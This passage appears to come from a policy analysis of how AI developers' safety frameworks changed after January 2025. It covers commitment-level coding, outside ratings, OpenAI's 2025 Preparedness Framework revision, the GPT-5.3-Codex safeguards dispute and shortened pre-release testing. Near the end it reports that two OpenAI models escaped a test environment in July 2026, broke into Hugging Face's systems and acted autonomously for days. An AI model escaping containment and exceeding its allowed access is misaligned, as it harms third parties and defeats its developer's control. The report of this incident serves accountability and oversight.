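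This analysis could underestimate the effect of policy, because executives may respond more to the general political mood than to any particular order or agreement. After hearing the vice-president dismiss AI safety in Paris, they could plausibly have concluded that no senior official would criticise them for doing less on safety, even though the government's testers were still at work. The effect of this change in mood is especially hard to isolate because it happened in the same weeks as DeepSeek's release.

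## Measuring whether written safety frameworks became weaker

If the policy turn loosened developers' written commitments, their safety frameworks should have weakened faster after January 2025 than before. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhu, who compared successive versions of the frameworks one commitment at a time and found that companies weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them. But the main counts include only one revision completed before the turn, Anthropic's from October 2024, and it had a higher ratio of weakened to strengthened commitments than most of the later revisions.

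### How the comparison works

Zhu collected the frameworks and each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven companies had more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main counts cover 12 of these pairs, leaving out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, one other Anthropic revision, and Google DeepMind's first revision, from February 2025.

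For each pair, the comparison had four steps:

1. List the commitments in the old version. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may".
2. Find the passage in the new version that covers the same subject. A commitment that has only moved to another section still has a match.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result.
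4. Record the outcome. The company may have retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it to another document. A commitment with no match in the old version is an addition.

Zhu ranks the wording of obligations from strongest to weakest as "will", "aim to", "may" and "recommend". In one version of Google DeepMind's framework, a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through further testing. In the next version, it "may be updated if deemed necessary", which is a weakening under this ranking. Zhu also counts a commitment as narrowed if a company drops an item from a list that begins with "including", but treats the change as immaterial if the list begins with "for example".

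This procedure produced 710 commitment instances. Zhu reports 306 material changes to existing commitments, and in 230 of them (75%) the company weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 additions.

The rows of the study's main table add up to 307 changes, one more than the stated total. The extra change is in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, for which the main table lists 24 changes and two later tables list 23. The main table also includes only 709 of the 710 commitment instances. Zhu may have coded one commitment as strengthened without counting it among those traced from the old version, which would explain both discrepancies. The weakening share is 75% with either total.

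### How reliable the counts are

Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 of them, which led to one correction. After three repeat runs with the same model, Zhu re-examined every row on which any run differed from the existing codes.

To measure agreement between coders, the study uses Krippendorff's alpha:

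alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The repeat runs had an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows and put the share of weakening at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's own codes for the same rows. The exact percentage therefore depends somewhat on the coder, but all three sets of codes show more weakening than strengthening.

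The lack of an independent human coder matters more because the author also designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones, because related models may make the same mistakes. The models also assessed documents written by their own developer, Anthropic. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the weakening share to 67%, so any bias in assessing its documents would not explain the overall pattern.

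Zhu counted 54 commitments with mixed changes as weakened. If we counted all 54 as strengthened instead, the weakened share would fall to 58%, which is still a majority.

Whether 75% is unusual is harder to judge, because the study doesn't compare safety frameworks with other kinds of document. In any industry and under any government, a company that writes an ambitious first policy and then finds some of its promises impractical would probably weaken more promises than it strengthened. To know how much weakening is normal, we would need similar counts for documents such as banks' risk policies or social media companies' privacy policies.

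### Before and after the policy turn

The same table allows a rough version of the prior-trend test. For each revision, the weakening share is:

weakening share = weakened ÷ (weakened + strengthened)

Here "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or relocated.

| Revision | New version published | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakening share | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 82% | 22 |
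| xAI, first draft to second | 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 10 |
| xAI, second draft to final | 20 August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 71% | 8 |
| xAI, August to December | 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 8 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 93% | 26 |
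| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 11 |
| xAI, December to June | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 71% | 10 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 9 |

Only the first row predates the policy turn, and its weakening share is 47 out of 57, or 82%. The combined share for the eleven later revisions is 183 out of 250, or 73%. On this measure, weakening did not make up a larger share of changes after the turn than before it.

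Anthropic's revision mostly weakened its framework while the Biden administration was still in office, so the policy turn was not necessary for a leading developer to do this. But we cannot infer from one company's revision what the industry's trend was in 2024, or whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have weakened their frameworks without the turn.

More research can do little to fill this gap. Only five of the twelve developers had published a framework before 20 January 2025, and only Anthropic had revised its framework by then. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. OpenAI published its two versions 16 months apart, 13 of them under Biden, and the table cannot show when in that period the company decided on each change.

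The weakening share also measures the direction of a company's changes but not their number. A company that changes ten commitments and weakens nine scores higher than one that changes a hundred and weakens eighty. An alternative measure is the fraction of the old version's commitments that the company weakened. For Anthropic, this was 47 of 73 (64%) in 2024 and 56 of 69 (81%) in 2026, so the second revision was more severe by both measures. The policy explanation predicts this increase, but stronger competition could also have caused it, as could problems that the company had found with its own rules since 2024.

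Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. It weakened 17 of 33 commitments (52%) in September 2025 but only 6 of 39 (15%) in April 2026, when it strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The federal government had not yet renewed its focus on safety, since the White House's order on early access to frontier models came two months later. If the policy turn was steadily encouraging weaker frameworks, something else outweighed it at Google DeepMind.

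### What Google DeepMind and Meta changed

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, removed several details that outsiders could have used to hold the company to its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out these changes in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. For example, version 2.0 described the threshold for models that speed up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced the number and the dates with "historical rates", which made it harder to tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

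Other thresholds also became less precise. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind merged two thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one shared definition. For biological and similar weapons, it replaced references to particular dangers, such as help making a self-replicating agent, with "uplift in reference scenarios". Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review a model, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

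Version 3.0 also let the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk it would add to the risk that competitors' models already posed. This is reasonable, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But Stelling and colleagues point out that such provisions make companies' standards depend on each other. If one competitor lowers its safeguards, the others can justify lowering theirs without changing their frameworks.

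By June 2026 the framework had also expanded to cover models that try to manipulate people, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons might therefore conclude that it became weaker, while someone worried about loss of control might see an improvement.

Meta's April 2026 revision is even harder to sum up. Under the old framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Under the new one, Meta is to "deploy with mitigations", provided it has strong evidence that these withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The practical weakening may be smaller than the new label suggests, because the old version also called for Meta to reduce the risk to moderate levels. Zhu coded the revision as a change in both directions, and therefore as a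 weakening. Meta disclosed it in its change log.

Meta was less open about an earlier edit. By 28 March 2025, two months after the policy turn began, it had replaced the file of its first framework with an altered one under the same version number. The new text narrowed the scope of the whole framework to models that exceeded the most capable ones available, dropping those that only matched them. This edit is not among the 306 changes because the main counts cover only versions with different labels.

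### Why additions complicate the count

Meta's 2026 revision also contained 57 new commitments, more than the 49 in the old version. The weakening share excludes these additions. If we counted every addition as a strengthening, Meta's share would fall from 46% to 14%, and the share for all twelve revisions would fall from 75% to 48%.

Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would be too generous, because a new commitment may be loosely worded or may replace a stronger one that the company removed. The number of commitments also depends on how a company writes, since one long paragraph may contain a single commitment in one framework and five in another. But leaving additions out is unfair to a company that has extended its framework to cover a danger it previously ignored. The counts therefore support the claim that companies mostly weakened their existing promises, but they do not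 show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

Additions make little difference to the comparison across the policy turn. If all of them are counted as strengthenings, the weakening share still falls, from 59% for Anthropic's 2024 revision to 46% for the later revisions combined.

New laws probably explain some of the additions. Companies made 121 of the 173 in 2026, after California's law on safety frameworks took effect and while developers were preparing for enforcement in the European Union. Regulation can also lead a company to promise less. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and in its change log it attributed the new schedule to "regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft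 seems to have reduced its commitment to the legal minimum.

California's law may have a similar effect on wording. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer "may" to "will". Some of the weakening in 2026 could be a response to more regulation, which is the opposite of the policy explanation.

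### Unannounced weakening

For each material change, Zhu also asked whether a reader of the company's own account would learn that the commitment had been weakened or strengthened. The answer was no for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. These figures cover eight revisions, because xAI published no account of its four.

Much of the difference arises because companies often said that a group of commitments had changed without saying that they had become weaker. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the same revision that removed the number from its AI research threshold. If a change counts as unannounced only when the company did not mention even the type of commitment involved, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced. The coding is also less reliable here. The two additional models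 agreed with Zhu's codes at an alpha of only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

If the pattern is real, it is slight evidence that companies still expected criticism from someone, though perhaps not from Washington. A company that thought nobody cared any more would have little reason to be vaguer about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives and acknowledges that the people who write change logs may simply be more interested in what is new.

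Unannounced changes also limit the test of stated reasons, because companies don't explain changes they don't mention. Anthropic's 2024 revision was the only one of the eight in which weakenings were better announced than strengthenings, but with only ten strengthenings this could easily be chance.

### Two outside assessments

Zhu's method measures whether a framework changed, but not how good it was originally. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and firm promises received higher scores than discretionary ones. One researcher proposed each score and two others reviewed it.

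Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more by adopting each other's best practices.

These low scores are not evidence of a decline. Eight of the twelve frameworks were versions from February 2025 or earlier, so their weaknesses mostly come from how the companies first wrote them. SaferAI also rated companies in 2024, but the two sets of scores cannot be compared because it used all of the companies' public documents then and only their frameworks this time. The 2025 scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's 2026 revision.

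The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including frameworks, testing and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in their own areas of expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

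| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

(The index's text also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but its score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. They wrote that Anthropic now promised only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors, and that OpenAI's framework left room to adjust requirements according to what competitors did. In their view, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had also backslid.

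When four rivals weaken the same kind of promise, a shared cause is likely. The reviewers describe conditions that concern what other companies do, which points towards competition. Policy could still have played a part, since a law binding every developer would have made such conditions less necessary. The index doesn't compare the pace of weakening before and after January 2025, so it cannot show whether the policy turn sped it up.

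Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several panel members share its concerns. This could affect the grades, which rest on judgement. It matters less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the frameworks. The index is also only partly independent of SaferAI's assessment, because it uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the index's own panel did the grading.

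A framework can become much weaker and still earn a high grade if it remains more detailed than other companies' frameworks. Anthropic received the highest framework grade of the nine companies four months after a revision in which 93% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them.

### Text and conduct

All of these studies measure what companies wrote. A company might weaken a promise it had never kept, which would make the document more accurate without changing the company's practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate those that do less.

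OpenAI is a good example of how far a company's written framework and its practice can diverge. Zhu found that OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside testing. This clearly weakened the text, but a year later the Future of Life Institute, which graded companies' testing on what they had done, ranked OpenAI first, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers.

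## OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after Trump's inauguration. Zhu counted 30 commitments that the revision weakened and 2 that it strengthened. This count shows the general direction of the revision, but not which changes mattered or why OpenAI made them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the original rules, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced them. Decisions follow the same steps in both. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

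The table compares the main provisions. The last column shows whether OpenAI mentioned each change in the 12-point changelog at the end of the new version.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction | In changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked categories | Outside the framework | Looser | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Research topic, no thresholds | Looser | Yes |
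| Model autonomy | One tracked category | Self-improvement tracked; other forms of autonomy are research topics | Unclear | Yes |
| Low and medium risk levels | Defined for every category | Gone | Unclear | Yes |
| "High" threshold for biological weapons | Includes helping an expert develop a new threat | Covers only help to novices with known threats | Looser | No |
| "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter | No |
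| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning depends on expected access, such as a release of the weights | Looser | No |
| Tests during training | Required at set increases in computing power | At a point OpenAI selects, if its forecasts justify it | Looser | No |
| Automated tests | No separate role | First test for every covered model | Unclear | Yes |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | A Safeguards Report | Stricter | Yes |
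| Models that act against their developer's intentions | Evidence of alignment at "critical" level | Safeguards also at "high" cyber level, for large-scale internal use | Stricter | In general terms |
| Independent audits | Promised, at a frequency OpenAI sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Looser | No |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | A lower priority | Looser | Yes |
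| Reports to the board | Monthly by default | No regular schedule | Looser | No |
| Publication of results | No explicit promise | Promised for major releases | Stricter | No |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Looser | Yes |

By this count, nine of the sixteen changes are looser, four are stricter and three could be either. Of the seven changes missing from the changelog, five are loosenings and two are improvements, so not all of the omissions make OpenAI look better.

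### Persuasion and the risk levels

In 2023 OpenAI would have rated a model "high" for persuasion if its output was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

The 2025 framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not qualify, and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

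*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to address persuasion through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher from outside the company thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a biological attack. Even if the researcher is right, the change loosened the framework, because the old version would have blocked the release of a model with a high persuasion score until OpenAI had reduced the risk.

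Dropping the low and medium levels made less difference. OpenAI could already release models rated medium, and had released o1 with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical and biological risks. OpenAI said the two levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. But outsiders lost an early warning, because a rise from low to medium had shown that a model was getting closer to a dangerous level.

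The rule for releasing dangerous models also changed less than some coverage suggested. The old limit of "medium" applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if its safeguards were good enough. Goldman and Kahn, however, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it took appropriate precautions.

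OpenAI changed how it judges the remaining risk. In 2023 it planned to repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Under the new framework, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk is left. This is an improvement because a determined attacker might still get harmful answers from a model that refused every question in a repeated test, and writing the report makes staff think about how the attacker would proceed. The drawback is that the new framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves the Safety Advisory Group to judge what is sufficient, whereas the 2023 framework had a written definition of "medium" risk for each danger.

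### Testing for the worst case

Fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised material, can bring out abilities that a general-purpose model doesn't show. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each type of misuse, so that it would see the "worst known case". In 2025 it promised instead to test a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best supporting software available, and to match the tests to the access users would have. It gave a model whose weights it planned to release as its example of when to fine-tune.

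This is defensible for a model that people can use only through OpenAI's servers, since most attackers could not retrain it. It is less reassuring if someone steals the weights.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change at once and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He was happy overall, though, that the company had updated the framework. "Quietly" seems fair, since OpenAI's changelog described this part of the revision as providing "more detail" about how the company draws out a model's abilities.

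OpenAI also dropped a promise to test a model during training whenever the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. It had a technical reason to reconsider this trigger, because its newer reasoning models could gain abilities with less additional training. But it did not replace it with another fixed trigger.

The larger role for automated tests is harder to classify. Every model the framework covers now goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI sets in advance. Slower tests, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, follow if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. If the automated scores stay below the warning levels, the group may clear the model without further tests. This lets OpenAI test more models more often, but it also makes OpenAI rely more on the automated tests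 to catch every danger.

The revision relaxed the threshold for biological weapons and made the one for cyberattacks stricter. A model that helps an expert develop a new biological threat used to count as high. Now such help counts only at the critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. For cyberattacks, OpenAI made the critical level easier to reach by no longer requiring exploits for all software. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the critical level for the first time. It described an ability to attack many well-protected systems, which might not have been enough under the old wording.

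### The clause on rivals

OpenAI did not say in 2023 what it would do if a rival took less care. In 2025 it added a clause for this case, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the revision, summarised with the words "we may adjust our requirements". Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to:

- confirm rigorously that another developer had built or released a model with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards
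- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune in response to the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. OpenAI had anticipated the objection and wrote the last condition explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom.

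The conditions are demanding as written, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The last condition also gives limited protection, because a company that always stays slightly more careful than its least careful rival can still lower its standards a long way if that rival keeps lowering its own.

The clause concerns how strong safeguards must be, including those for critical capabilities, and it excludes any change that would meaningfully raise the overall risk. Goldman and Kahn read it more broadly, to mean that OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

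In this clause, OpenAI cites a rival's conduct as a reason to demand less of itself. This is the revision's most direct evidence of competitive pressure, but it is limited. Like Google DeepMind in its similar provision, OpenAI justifies the clause in terms of added risk rather than market share. The clause also can't explain why OpenAI stopped promising monthly reports or independent audits. Nor was the idea new in 2025, since Anthropic had included a similar escape clause in its policy in October 2024, before the US election.

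OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause. It would have to say so publicly, and there is no sign that it has. Rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to this routine review, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's behaviour had affected a release.

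### Did policy enter the decision?

OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision. More capable models would need safeguards that took longer to plan. More frequent releases called for tests that could keep up. More companies were building frontier models, which made sharing ideas about safety more important. And OpenAI had learned from a year of using its own framework and reading other people's.

The second and third reasons involve the pace of the industry, so they fit the competition explanation fairly well, although OpenAI presented the faster releases as a result of technical progress. OpenAI did not mention the White House or lighter regulation in any of the four reasons. It also cited its support for state legislation in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content when it defended its decision on persuasion. It would have had little reason to advertise that support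 if it believed regulation was over.

OpenAI made a submission to the White House in March 2025, while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. The submission can show what OpenAI wanted from the government, but not why it rewrote its own safety rules. There appears to be no public evidence that the policy turn influenced that decision. The critics Goldman and Kahn quoted blamed revenue, competition and hubris, not the federal government.

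If policy influenced one of the changes, it was most likely the change on persuasion, because governments were also backing away from the subject. Britain had announced in February that its renamed institute would not focus on freedom of speech. According to Goldman and Kahn, the latest draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. This evidence is circumstantial, and the European drafters may simply have agreed with the anonymous researcher that such tests are difficult.

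The dates also don't establish whether the policy turn led to the revision. OpenAI's update for the Paris summit shows that the revision was under way by early February 2025, so it had probably begun before Trump took office. But the update gave few details of the coming changes, and it still described persuasion as a tracked risk and the medium limit as the current rule.

A footnote in the new framework credits Meta's "recent" framework with partly informing the five criteria that OpenAI used to exclude persuasion. Meta published that framework in February 2025, so unless OpenAI had seen a draft, it finished the criteria after the policy turn had begun. The footnotes also show that OpenAI took the idea of Safeguards Reports from Anthropic. Developers were copying both stricter and looser practices from each other, which can make several companies change at once without common pressure from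 government.

A press inquiry may explain the exact day of publication. OpenAI published the framework shortly after Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, asked about the departure of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's preparedness team. A spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the framework. By then OpenAI had divided the team's work among several groups and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. The 2023 framework had assigned a dedicated team to run the tests and send the monthly reports, so the reorganisation may explain why some of those promises disappeared.

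### What the framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that many of the remaining promises are weaker than they look. They used a method from the study of design that examines what an object makes people do or lets them do, and classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action.

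They concluded that the framework asks for some tests but requires none. It prioritizes only three of the 24 types of AI risk in a widely used database, although OpenAI tests for some of the others outside the framework. It encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, since it asks for no extra safeguards below the high level. The chief executive can also bypass the Safety Advisory Group or reject its advice.

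Coggins and colleagues give a useful account of how much discretion OpenAI has, but it is not evidence of a decline, because they examined only the 2025 version. The 2023 version describes the chief executive's power to act without the advisory group in almost the same words. OpenAI did make a smaller change in 2025, when it removed the requirement that he consult the board on appointing the group's members.

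Their standard is also impossible for any voluntary policy to meet. They find that the framework makes no demands partly because it is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", which is equally true of every other company's framework. They also argue that the board is a weak check because the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads its safety committee. Their source is an announcement from May 2024, but Obsolete reports that he had left the committee by that September. The board's power to overrule him therefore looks somewhat more independent than they suggest, although the board may choose not to use it.

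When Obsolete asked about a report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, a company spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Neither version of the framework sets a minimum time for testing, so citing the new one didn't settle the question.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious public dispute over whether OpenAI had followed the new framework came in February 2026 and concerned one of the stricter provisions. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated its cybersecurity capability as high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive proof that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, which covered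 hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network.

OpenAI added safeguards against misuse. According to its *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), which the framework also requires for a model rated high in cybersecurity before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

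*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

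Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The framework's table of thresholds has one column for the risks of a highly capable model and another for the safeguards OpenAI requires. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the risks column, where it helps describe how a model might escape the company's controls. The safeguards column lists the misalignment protections without condition. Calvin's reading is therefore closer to the text, although OpenAI's reading explains why someone would have written the requirement.

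The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Instead, OpenAI stated its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. Whatever OpenAI originally intended, this interpretation narrowed a safeguard the first time it would have applied.

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, by not following its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under the Californian and European laws, so it may not be obvious which of its promises a court would enforce.

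The timing does not fit the policy explanation well. If OpenAI did skip a required safeguard, it did so a month after a law had made it riskier for the company to break its own rules. Competition is at least as plausible a motive, since Nolan describes the release as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. But no internal evidence shows why OpenAI chose the narrower reading.

OpenAI's defence became harder to apply to later models in July 2026, when two of them escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this clearly amounted to long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*). OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say whether the models had reached its critical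 threshold. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

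## How long models were tested before release, from GPT-4 onwards

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for testing, so the company can shorten its tests without changing the text. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had done so. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had only days with o3 two years later. OpenAI released several models between those two, and most of the shortening that anyone can date had happened by September 2024, before the policy turn. The report is therefore weaker evidence for the policy explanation than the release dates of GPT-4 and o3 suggest.

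### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On its web page for the model, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests as well as testing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for flaws. Outside red-teaming therefore began about seven months before the launch.

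The experts tested a series of unfinished versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had tested several similar versions earlier. If we counted only tests of the final model, GPT-4's testing would also have lasted "days".

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Despite the long testing period, it called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

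OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the framework's tests into a single week. Three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

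Unusually for a story based on anonymous sources, OpenAI confirmed the main fact. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the newspaper that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed". He also described how the team had prepared:

- In April he agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
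- The team did dry runs in the weeks before the launch, so that it could start as soon as it had the model.
- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

The test was rushed but not careless. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time for testing in future.

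The week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that work came before the May launch, and the rest came after it but before OpenAI released the model's voice mode, which it had held back.

Outside red-teamers had access to the o1 series from early August to mid-September 2024, about six weeks, according to OpenAI's system card. METR reportedly had about ten days. OpenAI released the first model in the series, o1-preview, on 12 September and the full o1 on 5 December. The American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, tested the full o1 during "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

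### The Financial Times report

Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper published the story on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. Summaries of the story differ on who the eight were. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes them all as staff or outside testers who had been given only days themselves, while *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) calls them people familiar with the matter. Testers' accounts of their own experience would be stronger evidence than accounts from people who knew about it, some perhaps at second hand.

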